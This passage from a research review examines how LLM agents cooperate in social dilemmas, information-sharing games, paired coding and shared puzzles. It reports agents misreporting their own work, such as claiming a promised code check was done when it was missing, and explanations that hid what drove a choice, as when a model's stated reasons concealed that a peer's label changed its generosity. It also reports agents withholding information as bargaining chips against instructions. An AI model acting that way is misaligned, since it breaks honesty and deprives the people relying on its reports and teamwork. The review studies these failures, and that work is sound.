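The ranking almost reversed in the *stag hunt*, a coordination game in which both players do best if both choose the ambitious option, but each has reason to play safe if the other might. Agents averaged 3.7 out of 5 points without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. Contracts may have been an unnecessary complication, since the players already wanted the same outcome.

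### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

The theory predicts that reputation should help about as much as repetition, but the agents gained far less from it. One possible reason is uncertainty about the other players' intentions, which 58 per cent of the agents' explanations mentioned when partners changed. Hardly any mentioned returning a favour. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time, which gave them bad records from the start. Agents then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

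Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so the difference could partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time.

Agents cooperated less when they had the fuller record, even though it should have helped them distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. They may have struggled with the long nested histories; agents with longer memories also cooperated less in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. More surprisingly, cooperation was also lower when further rounds were more likely. With the basic record, agents achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma when δ was 0.7, but 32 per cent when it was 0.9. The scoring may explain part of this. Every game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight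 when δ was lower. If cooperation fades over time, a lower δ produces a higher score even if the agents behave identically.

Changing partners reduced cooperation much less in the small models tested in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, where the largest drop was 5 percentage points, in Gemma.

Reputation can work much better when agents describe one another's behaviour in words. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a *donation game*, in which one agent can give up *c* points so that another gains *b*. The two never meet again, and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If agents help only those with a good reputation, donating costs *c* now but earns *b* a round later. Suppose that a point in the next round is worth γ points today. Donating then pays when γ*b* is at least *c*, or:

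$$\gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and the recipient could post a public message about the donor. The four models that the researchers class as reasoning models never donated without this gossip. With it, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode always donated, o4-mini donated 98 per cent of the time, and the other two donated about 70 per cent of the time. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly defected, as theory predicts even with gossip.

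These agents responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. But the future mattered more to them than it did in CoopEval, and their messages conveyed approval or blame as well as facts. The approval or blame seems to matter, because cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 that had no agreed meaning.

### What happens when high earners spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection for high earners. They started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more. In the one-shot games, this eliminated GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and the group's share of the possible gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent. With repetition, the group's share rose from 59 to 99 per cent, and with mediation or contracts it reached almost 100. They couldn't run the simulation for reputation because partners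 changed, so there were no fixed match-ups to compare.

Selection therefore favors cooperation under the changed rules, even though it works against cooperation in the original games. It also changes how the models rank by payoff. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second in the initial mixture and second to last in the final one, after the models it had profited from became rarer.

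The simulation only recalculated earnings from games the models had already played, so near-perfect cooperation means that the remaining models cooperated with one another. A new model built to exploit them could change the result. Group size might also matter, as it did when Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in the collective-risk game.

### What these rules require in practice

In the experiments, software recorded every move and transferred the points, but outside them somebody has to provide these services. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that reputation, delegation and contracts all depend on social infrastructure, such as a way to verify who an agent is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and Huang, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would trace actions to those responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

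A contract works only if an enforcer can observe the agents' actions and collect payments, and if the terms cover what actually happens. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents crossing a board of coloured squares, where each step uses up a chip of the same colour. On some boards, neither agent could finish without the other's chips. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both agents finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract and 79 per cent of the time when software carried out the terms they had negotiated. When the contract was left as a conversation that another model interpreted at each turn, both finished only 46 per cent of the time.

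Under the conversational contracts, agents promised help with about as many squares as under the software ones, usually too few to finish. But agents with conversational contracts were less willing to make the extra trades they still needed, and more often cited the contract as their reason for refusing. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none if it convinces agents that they have nothing left to negotiate.

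Mediators need to be trustworthy. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. As hostile agents joined, mediation held up better than contracts, reputation scores or sanctions. Even the most effective attack tested reduced honest agents' earnings by only 13.3 per cent. But the simulation software was the mediator, so it couldn't cheat. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of Grok agents and found that a central host prevented crime only while the organisation running it was honest. They recommend a shared record that every party checks, using a protocol they helped design.

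Reputation works only if agents keep the same identity. Suppose that an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can defect and return under a new name. If others cooperate with newcomers, it earns 3 points every round instead of 2, and even a high chance of further rounds won't deter it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, an agent gains by cheating when the immediate gain exceeds the sum of the future business lost, the cost of starting again and any deposit forfeited. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a deposit of more than 1 point, lost with each defection, would make defection unprofitable. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive and so may reduce the effort agents put into it.

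How hard these requirements are to meet depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. A company can impose a contract or mediator on its own agents, but not on strangers' agents in an open network, where new identities may be very easy to create. The same rules could also make collusion easier to sustain.

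### Making the agents prosocial instead

Developers could do without many of these mechanisms by making agents care about others. Suppose an agent values another player's points at a fraction *w* of its own. If it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, it loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, which the agent values at 2*w*. When *w* is above one half, the agent gains by its own standards, so it will cooperate even in a one-shot game with no record, mediator or payment.

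Prosocial agents could also help when contracts leave some situations uncovered. Ng and Shen cite a 2026 proof by Huang and colleagues that no mechanism can then completely close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and what would be best for the group. Agents that give weight to the group's welfare can close it.

Training agents to cooperate doesn't always work as hoped. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B to be prosocial or antisocial and had groups of five share a fishery. The prosocial groups kept the fishery going substantially longer than the antisocial ones, but only 6 of 15 lasted the full 12 months. Groups of the original model were stable, so the prosocial training seems to have made the model worse at managing the fishery. A single prosocial agent did little harm among four copies of the original model, and 14 of 15 such groups lasted the year.

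Tewolde and colleagues doubt that prosocial training or prompting is robust, because it relies on every developer or user choosing to adopt it. An agent with *w* above one half earns nothing when it meets a selfish one, which earns 3 points. Users who compare earnings have a reason to switch to the selfish agent, as the simulated selection in one-shot games illustrates. Tewolde and colleagues also worry that training models to reason may make them less prosocial.

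An AI agent also acts on behalf of a user. Wyse and colleagues point out that a person who gives an agent access to a bank account would not want it to give money away whenever the money would do more good elsewhere. They argue that such an agent should put its user's interests first and cooperate when both sides benefit.

A compromise is to train agents to cooperate but stop when others take advantage of them, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims to do. This protects the agents better than unconditional generosity. But the training works best when actions are observable and identities last, because an agent can only respond to defections it can see and can only hold them against a partner it recognises.

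## Do AI agents help one another when they share a goal and help is free?

Agents that are instructed to help and lose nothing by helping shouldn't need contracts, mediators or reputation, which are remedies for agents that gain by defecting. Yadav and colleagues tested this with eight models released in 2025, using the information-sharing game described earlier. The best model completed nearly four fifths of the tasks that perfect teamwork would have allowed, while two completed less than a fifth. In some of the weaker teams, agents left many requests unanswered, although they would have lost nothing by answering.

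### How the game works

Ten copies of a model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. They start with different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces chosen at random. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can send any number of requests and pieces, and submit any task for which it has all four pieces. Completing a task earns the agent $10,000 and a new task.

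Agent *i*'s own revenue and the group's revenue are therefore:

$$R_i = \$10{,}000 \times (\text{tasks that agent } i \text{ submits}), \qquad W = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_{10}$$

The agents are told to maximise *W*. Sending information can raise *W* and doesn't change the sender's *R*, so this isn't a social dilemma. A selfish agent has a reason to withhold information only if its colleagues insist on trading, because it can then use the information to bargain. That reason disappears if everyone follows the instructions.

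The best policy is simple: ask every holder for each missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so it can finish two tasks every two rounds. For the whole group, that makes:

$$10 \text{ agents} \times 2 \text{ tasks} \times \frac{20 \text{ rounds}}{2} = 200 \text{ tasks}$$

A script that followed this policy averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling. The average exceeded 200 because senders keep copies of what they send, so information spreads and agents already hold everything they need for some new tasks. If each agent starts with ten pieces and everyone plays perfectly, an agent holds over half of the 100 pieces by the last few rounds. About one new task in ten can then be submitted immediately.

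### Asking and answering

A team can underperform because its agents won't send information, or because they don't ask the right colleagues or forget to submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the information exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability.

In one version, software truthfully answered every request, so any shortfall had to come from agents asking or submitting poorly. In the other, software requested every missing piece from every listed holder, and the agents decided whether to answer. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall there to agents withholding, delaying or falsifying information.

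| Tasks completed (% of ceiling) | Agents do everything | Automatic answers | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 95 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26 | 86 |
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 14 | 30 |

Automating answers raised o3's performance from 17 to 95 per cent of the ceiling, so its agents could already request information and submit tasks. Automating requests instead left it at 15 per cent, so its problem was mainly in answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents had the opposite problem. They answered well but were poor at getting what they needed. o3's agents exchanged roughly 1,000 messages per game, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but finished about a fifth as many tasks.

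The experiment shows which side of the exchange fails more clearly than it shows why. When requests were automatic, agents still had to submit their own tasks, and o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had every piece. That failure is not withholding, but if o3 had submitted all of them, it would have finished about 73 tasks, or 36 per cent of the ceiling, so most of the shortfall would remain.

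o3-mini's result is harder to explain. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software took over the asking, although more requests shouldn't make an agent less willing to share. It still answered 77 per cent of them. The automatic requests went to every holder in every round, and may simply have swamped it.

Some agents may also have held back information because they mistakenly thought they would lose whatever they sent. The published prompt uses the word "transfer" and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". An agent with this belief could have discovered its mistake after sending one piece, because the piece would still have been on its list.

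### How firm are the rankings?

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's score and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For example, o3 did much worse than the less capable o3-mini. But with only eight models, a correlation would need to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

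Each model played only five games per setting. The top and bottom of the ranking look secure, since in 30-round games Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83 per cent of the ceiling and o3 reached 25 per cent. The middle is less certain, because DeepSeek-R1 reached 46 per cent in the standard game but 76 per cent in ten-round games and 68 per cent in 30-round games. Its lower score in the standard game may have been bad luck.

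Larger groups did worse in some cases. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65 to 51 per cent of the ceiling, and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 20 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only slightly, to 73 per cent.

### What the agents wrote

The prompt required agents to explain their strategy every round in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting oneself first. They found such phrases in 39 per cent of o3's entries, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

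The number in each piece of data is only its content, and a piece with a high number earns no more than one with a low number. One o3 agent apparently imagined a market in which some information was worth more, writing that "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip."

A keyword search is a crude way to find motives because it counted every use of the word "leverage", including innocent ones. Agents also saw their earlier thoughts in each new prompt, so one idea about trading could influence the rest of the game. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's entries contained the search phrases, although Yadav and colleagues class the model as unwilling to share. The o3-mini games in this analysis averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with 103 in the main results, so the thoughts seem to come from different games than the main results do.

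Even an explicit reason may not be the real one, as with the reasoning models that followed hints without mentioning them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models also give misleading explanations when researchers haven't planted a hint.

The same problem arises when agents decide whether to help each other. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on a simulated procurement task alongside another agent that needed resources. Claude gave the other agent resources 51 per cent of the time when it was GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", and 15 per cent of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5".

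Claude usually didn't mention the label in its justifications. In 76 per cent of sessions with a peer labelled as Claude, it explained its generosity as maximising efficiency. In 87 per cent of sessions with peers labelled as other models, it explained its refusals as a need to focus on its own task. Changing the label revealed that it made the difference, which reading these explanations would not have done.

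Yadav and colleagues accept that agents may rationalise their choices, but argue that patterns this consistent across games must reflect something real. That is plausible for o3, because its talk of bargaining fits its failure to answer requests. Messages between agents are better evidence than private thoughts, since demanding something in return is itself a way of withholding. The paper prints a sample game, without naming the model, in which one agent answers an urgent request by asking, "What can you offer in exchange?"

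### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a short procedure to the prompt that told agents to request everything they needed, send information when asked, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information shared. The third hid the other agents' earnings.

| Tasks completed (ceiling: 204) | No remedy | Procedure | Bonus | Hidden earnings |
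|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The procedure improved every model, and DeepSeek-R1 caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which suggests that o3 could have answered many more requests than it did without the bonus. But the bonus would also have compensated an agent that wrongly thought it was giving its information away, so the result doesn't show whether o3 had been unwilling to help or had made that mistake.

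Yadav and colleagues call the bonus small, at 10 per cent of a task's value for each piece sent. But a task needs four pieces, so if other agents send all of them, the senders collect $4,000 in total, or 40 per cent of what the task earns. The game ignored duplicate transfers, so agents couldn't collect bonuses by sending the same piece repeatedly.

The paper concludes that procedures help models that struggle with the work, while bonuses help models that can do the work but don't share. GPT-5-mini is an exception. It did very well when answers were automated and badly when requests were automated, which put it in the second group, yet it gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. The procedure includes an instruction to send what others request, so it also addresses the failure to share. GPT-5-mini may not have inferred that maximising the group's revenue ruled out bargaining.

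The game's prompts may make a shared project look like a contest, despite the instruction to cooperate. Every prompt includes a "Revenue Board" that lists what each agent has earned, with the receiving agent's own line marked "YOU", and a warning that agents can falsify the information they send.

When the researchers hid the board to test this, o3-mini's output rose by 29 per cent. However, they also removed public system notices and the agents' record of their own past thoughts. Output could have risen because the agents no longer had their old bargaining plans, rather than because they could no longer see rivals' earnings. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 per cent, but results varied so much between games that this may be chance.

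### Newer models that nobody told to help

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 more recent models without asking them to cooperate. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could test each function only eight times and was scored on its own predictions. All five had the same functions, so pooling their results would have given them 40 observations of each. The prompt mentioned a message board but not the other agents or what they were working on.

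In the November 2026 results, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about five messages per game, GPT-6.1 Sol 28, Gemini 4 Argon 29 and GPT-6 Astra 35. Models that did better alone tended to post more, unlike in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where capability and performance were unrelated.

Silence here is weaker evidence of unwillingness than o3's unanswered requests, because agents that never looked at the board didn't know that anyone needed help. Posting isn't evidence of selfless help either, since an agent that starts an exchange may get useful data back. GPT-6.1 Sol's groups offered information freely at first, but kept going mainly when the exchange was useful. When agents could test each function 16 times, the groups posted about 3.5 messages before reading any from a peer, whether or not they had functions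 in common. After that, they posted another 32 if all the functions matched and 8 if none did.

Agents also have to share information early enough for it to help. Claude Fable 5.1's agents usually solved their tasks alone and then posted a summary, which other agents rarely read. Gemini 4 Argon's agents sometimes agreed on who would test what before using up their tests. Gemini's average score rose from 0.63 without the board to 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect and always guessing zero earns about 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained only about 0.1, though their agents posted about as much or more.

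Agents that already have work of their own often don't offer help. Cassel and colleagues let agents see messages from a peer that was struggling with a mathematical proof. Of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help most often, in 29 per cent of sessions. By contrast, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined an incident in which many OpenAI agents shared information freely, sometimes at the risk of failing their own tasks.

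### When agents don't know what others are missing

In the study by Yadav and colleagues, agents could see who held each piece and ask for it by name, so it was easy to know what to share. In many teams, nobody knows which facts the others lack. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) studied this problem with 65 group decisions in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

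In one of them, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. No single fact seems decisive, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, which people can still reach by road.

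Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. No agent gained by keeping a fact private, and agents used the missing facts well once they had them. The groups failed because agents kept discussing facts they all knew and didn't ask what others might know.

People have the same difficulty. On three of these problems, discussion raised human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent correct, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent with all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that giving the discussion a simple structure substantially improved results for several model families. A bonus for sharing would be less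 likely to help, because an agent that doesn't realise the others lack a fact has no particular reason to mention it.

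## Why do teams of AI agents fail at work they are trying to share?

AI agents can fail at a shared task even when they have the same goal, can talk freely, and could each do the whole task alone. Programming is well suited to studying these coordination failures because automated tests can check whether the finished software works.

### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) compared pairs of coding agents with single agents on 652 tasks. Each task is to add two new features to a real open-source program. In a pair, each agent builds one feature on its own copy of the program, without seeing the description of the other feature. The agents can message each other at any time, but have no other way to learn what their partner is doing. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds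 only if every test passes.

The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, so the features can coexist. But the features usually affect the same code, and in 77 per cent of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted when merged.

For comparison, a single agent had to add both features by itself.

| Tasks solved | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each | Fall |
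|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Across all five models, pairs solved 46 per cent fewer tasks than single agents. Khatua and colleagues also report losses of 30 per cent, 41 per cent (after adjusting for difficulty) and about half (for the leading models), so people quote different figures for their result.

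Dividing the work shouldn't by itself lower the success rate. If an agent gets any one feature right with probability *q*, and the features are independent, both will work with probability *q*² whether one agent writes them or two. The extra failures must come from fitting the two pieces together. Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams, but they didn't give the tasks to people. Human programmers can also usually look at each other's code, which these agents could not do.

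Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this fall is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. A rate of 68.6 per cent for two features implies about 83 per cent for each, which would give 57 per cent for three features and 47 per cent for four, well above what the teams achieved.

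### Why talking didn't help

Khatua and colleagues ran the tasks again with messages switched off, and success rates did not change significantly. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time either way. Claude pairs succeeded 25.9 per cent of the time with messages and 27.3 per cent without.

These figures were measured after the researchers' software had tried to repair clashes between the agents' changes. When an ordinary merge failed, the software first tried keeping both agents' lines and then tried a small language model trained to tidy up clashes. Without these repairs, however, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent and Claude's from 12.3 to 16.7 per cent. The repairs apparently fixed the same clashes that talking would have prevented, so a team without repair software might gain something from talking, at least if it used one of the two strongest models.

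Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, and the useful ones were mostly about who would edit which lines. Pairs that set out a plan in the first message had clashing changes 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for other pairs, though changes that merge cleanly can still fail to work together.

One failed pair was working on Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates. Jinja has a function that groups items, for example users by city. The first agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values. By default they should count as the same. The second agent had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code, so the agents had to coordinate.

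They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words. The first agent announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and told its partner exactly where to insert the second option. The second agent agreed to wait. Then, to avoid a clash, it wrote both options into its own copy. In its status message, it gave the wrong default for the first agent's option, one that would treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The first agent had the right default in its own code and had mentioned it earlier, but didn't object, and the task failed.

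Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents had agreed on where to edit but not on what to write, and that one message about the default would have prevented the failure. But each agent had already stated a default, and the two defaults conflicted. Another message would have helped only if the agent receiving it had compared it with its own code.

The researchers then read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. They sorted the causes into three groups:

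| Cause | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations of the partner | 42% | An agent hears that its partner will add some code, then works as if that code won't exist |
| Promises not kept | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it done, but the check is missing after the merge |
| Information not passed on | 26% | An agent asks which of two approaches its partner prefers and gets no answer |

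These shares come from only 50 runs (21, 16 and 13 cases), so their order could easily change in a larger sample. The groups also overlap. For example, the Jinja failure could count as either a wrong expectation or poor communication.

Some pairs coordinated well. They explicitly divided the work and both confirmed the division, or they assigned each agent its own range of lines. In other successful runs, one agent described two complete plans and asked its partner to choose. Khatua and colleagues found these habits mainly in successful runs, but they were rare even there.

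### Sharing a puzzle that one agent can solve

Programming mixes coordination with many other difficulties. Sun, Wang and colleagues (August 2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used puzzles instead, most of which a strong model can solve alone. They split each puzzle into two parts, neither of which is enough to find the answer. In a maze, for example, each agent sees about half the squares. Two copies of a model then talk until one of them ends the conversation with an answer, which a program scores from 0 to 1. The *collaboration tax* is the difference between two average scores:

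$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{one agent, whole puzzle}} - s_{\text{two agents, one part each}}$$

The tax divided by the first score is the share of its performance that a model loses by working in a pair. The researchers tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, with 50 runs of each combination. They also gave a single agent both parts, still separate, to test whether joining them was the hard step.

| Average score | Routes and mazes | Relationships, such as family trees | Constraints, such as timetables |
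|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent, both parts separately | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents, one part each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average share lost by working in a pair | 44% | 24% | 15% |

A single agent lost very little by having to join the parts. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the loss appeared only when two agents had to do it together. Conversations that reached the limit of 50 exchanges don't explain the loss either. Only 4 per cent of completed runs did so, and leaving them out changed the overall loss from 28.1 to 27.4 per cent.

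Every model's performance dropped most on route tasks and least on constraint tasks. Agents sharing a map must agree on where to start counting and whether rows or columns come first, and one wrong step makes the rest of a route wrong. But mistakes can also spread through a timetable, so this spread can't fully explain the difference.

Stronger models lost much less from working in pairs than the weakest models, which lost about half their score. GPT-5 averaged 0.99 alone and 0.93 in pairs, a loss of about 6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 8 per cent. On constraint puzzles, Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.58 alone, so some of its pairs' mistakes would probably have happened without a partner.

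This supports Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will ease as models improve. But the same models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost 42 and 45 per cent in CooperBench. One likely reason for the difference is that half a maze doesn't change and fits in a single message, so an agent only has to send it once. A program keeps changing as both agents work, so what one agent knows about the other's code soon goes out of date.

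### Four places where a conversation breaks down

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations, grouped them by type, and arranged the types into four stages:

| Stage | What a successful pair does | What happened in one failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | States only facts that come from one of the two parts | A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns, and reported walls that weren't there |
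| Querying | Asks the partner for missing facts | Two GPT-4o-mini agents took turns announcing clues, and neither asked for one |
| Integration | Writes out the combined picture before deciding | Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents agreed on the first step through a maze, then stopped |
| Re-derivation | Has the partner work through the answer before accepting it | A DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall in it, planned a route through the wall and ended the conversation |

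One possible explanation is a cascade, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. At least two stages were missing in 67 per cent of failed runs, which fits this explanation. But a weak pair of agents might also do every stage badly, and 13 per cent of failed runs had all four stages, so missing stages can't explain every failure.

Changing the agents' behaviour is a better test. The researchers added four rules to the prompt: cite the source of every claim, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and don't finish until the partner has recalculated the answer. Together, the rules recovered about 38 per cent of the loss (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 52). The agents took fewer turns, though their messages were longer, so the improvement didn't come just from longer conversations.

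The rules that mattered differed by type of puzzle. Removing the rule about recalculating eliminated almost all of the gain on route puzzles. The rule about citing sources mattered most for relationship puzzles, and the rule about asking questions mattered most for constraint puzzles.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The main results show an average gain of 0.079 points, but a supplementary comparison shows a gain of only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score of 0.402 is far below the average for all pairs, which suggests that the researchers mostly tested the rules on weaker models. GPT-5 has much less to gain from the rules than those models do.

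A strong partner helps as well. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.35, but when GPT-4.1-nano worked with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the pairs averaged between 0.71 and 0.76. Each mixed pair scored above the midpoint of what its two models scored when paired with copies of themselves, but below what two copies of the stronger model scored. A competent agent can apparently make up for some of its partner's weaknesses, though not all, by asking the questions and doing the checking that its partner leaves out.

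### Ten agents who can't talk

Coordination is harder still when agents can't exchange messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others were playing.

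The group fails if every agent uses the obvious method of guessing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the target is 173. All ten agents guess 25, which totals 250 and is too high. They then guess 12, which totals 120 and is too low. After trying 18, 15, 16 and 17, they have found that 17 each gives 170 and 18 each gives 180. Ten identical guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents will alternate between 17 and 18 forever. To hit 173, three agents must guess 18 and seven must guess 17, but they have no way to agree on who does what.

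The group therefore needs its members to behave differently. Riedl cites a 2024 experiment by Goldstone and colleagues in which human groups solved the game reliably by taking complementary roles, with some people adjusting their guesses and others keeping theirs the same. In preliminary tests, groups of agents succeeded more often when Riedl raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

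Riedl tried to create such roles through the prompt, running 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the rules and some advice on guessing. In the second, each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents got characters and were told to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

Giving the agents characters made lasting differences within a group more common, such as one agent always guessing a little high, and the instruction to think about others made them more common still. The guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's error in the next round only when the agents had that instruction. Riedl takes this link as a sign that the group was acting as a unit.

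But the groups didn't succeed significantly more often. The instruction's estimated benefit through better coordination narrowly missed statistical significance. All three prompts may have undermined their own effect by telling every agent to start by guessing the middle of the range, the same habit that makes identical agents fail.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt:

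| Groups that found the target | Rules and advice only | With characters | With characters and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |

Giving agents different personas seems to have helped Gemini and Qwen3. Adding an instruction to think about one another had no clear further benefit and may have made Qwen3 perform worse.

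Agents running Qwen3, which Riedl classes as a reasoning model, also had a problem of their own: they sometimes never finished deciding. An agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, and notice that no whole number lies between them. This happened because the other agents had changed their guesses too. Some Qwen3 agents missed this and kept rereading the instructions. Others saw it but couldn't predict what the rest would do next, because the rest were trying to make the same prediction. They kept repeating the same reasoning, even when they had correctly recognised that the group was oscillating.

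Riedl calls this *paralysis under coordination ambiguity*. More thinking couldn't settle the question, because the agent didn't have the information it needed. Riedl improved the Qwen3 groups' performance by adding one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent to repeat its last guess if it caught itself reconsidering more than once. Besides ending the loops, this may have helped the agents coordinate, because the group needs an agent to keep its guess while others adjust. Qwen3's success rates therefore aren't strictly comparable with those of the other models.

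### Have newer models stopped making these mistakes?

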